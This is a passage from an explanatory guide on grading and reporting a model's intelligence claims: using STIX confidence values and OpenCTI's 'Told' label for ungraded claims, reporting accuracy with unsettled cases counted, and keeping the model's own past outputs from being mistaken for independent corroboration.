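If a patrol leaves for the quarry in an hour and can't wait for the registry, the service can send out the claim with the system's past accuracy and the words "not yet graded". It should not enter a 6, because that means an evaluator looked and found no basis for comparison. In STIX, a missing confidence value can mean either a 6 or that the creator did not enter a value, so the sender should state in the text which applies.

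OpenCTI has a more suitable label, "Told", on its scale for how the source obtained the information. It means that someone told the source, who did not verify the claim. The patrol learns more from this label than it would from a number. The service should also keep a list of everyone who received the ungraded claim, so that it can send them the grade once there is one.

### Claims that nobody can settle

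Some claims remain unsettled, perhaps because the registry burned down or the armed group never revealed what it planned. If the service counts only settled claims, its record may not represent the rest.

Suppose that in addition to the 400 settled answers at 95% confidence or more, there were 100 that nobody could settle. If all 100 were right, the true accuracy would be 420 of 500, or 84%. If all were wrong, it would be 320 of 500, or 64%. Because the true figure is unknown, the service should report "320 of 400 settled answers, with 100 unsettled" rather than just 80%. The range is wider for judgments about intentions because a larger share of them stays unsettled.

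An unsettled claim can also mislead the evaluator later. If the Norvik Stone entry stays in the file for two years and a clerk then asks the same model about the quarry, the evaluator may mistake the old entry for independent support for the new answer. To prevent this, the service should mark every claim that came from the model, and the evaluator should ignore those claims when grading its new answers.
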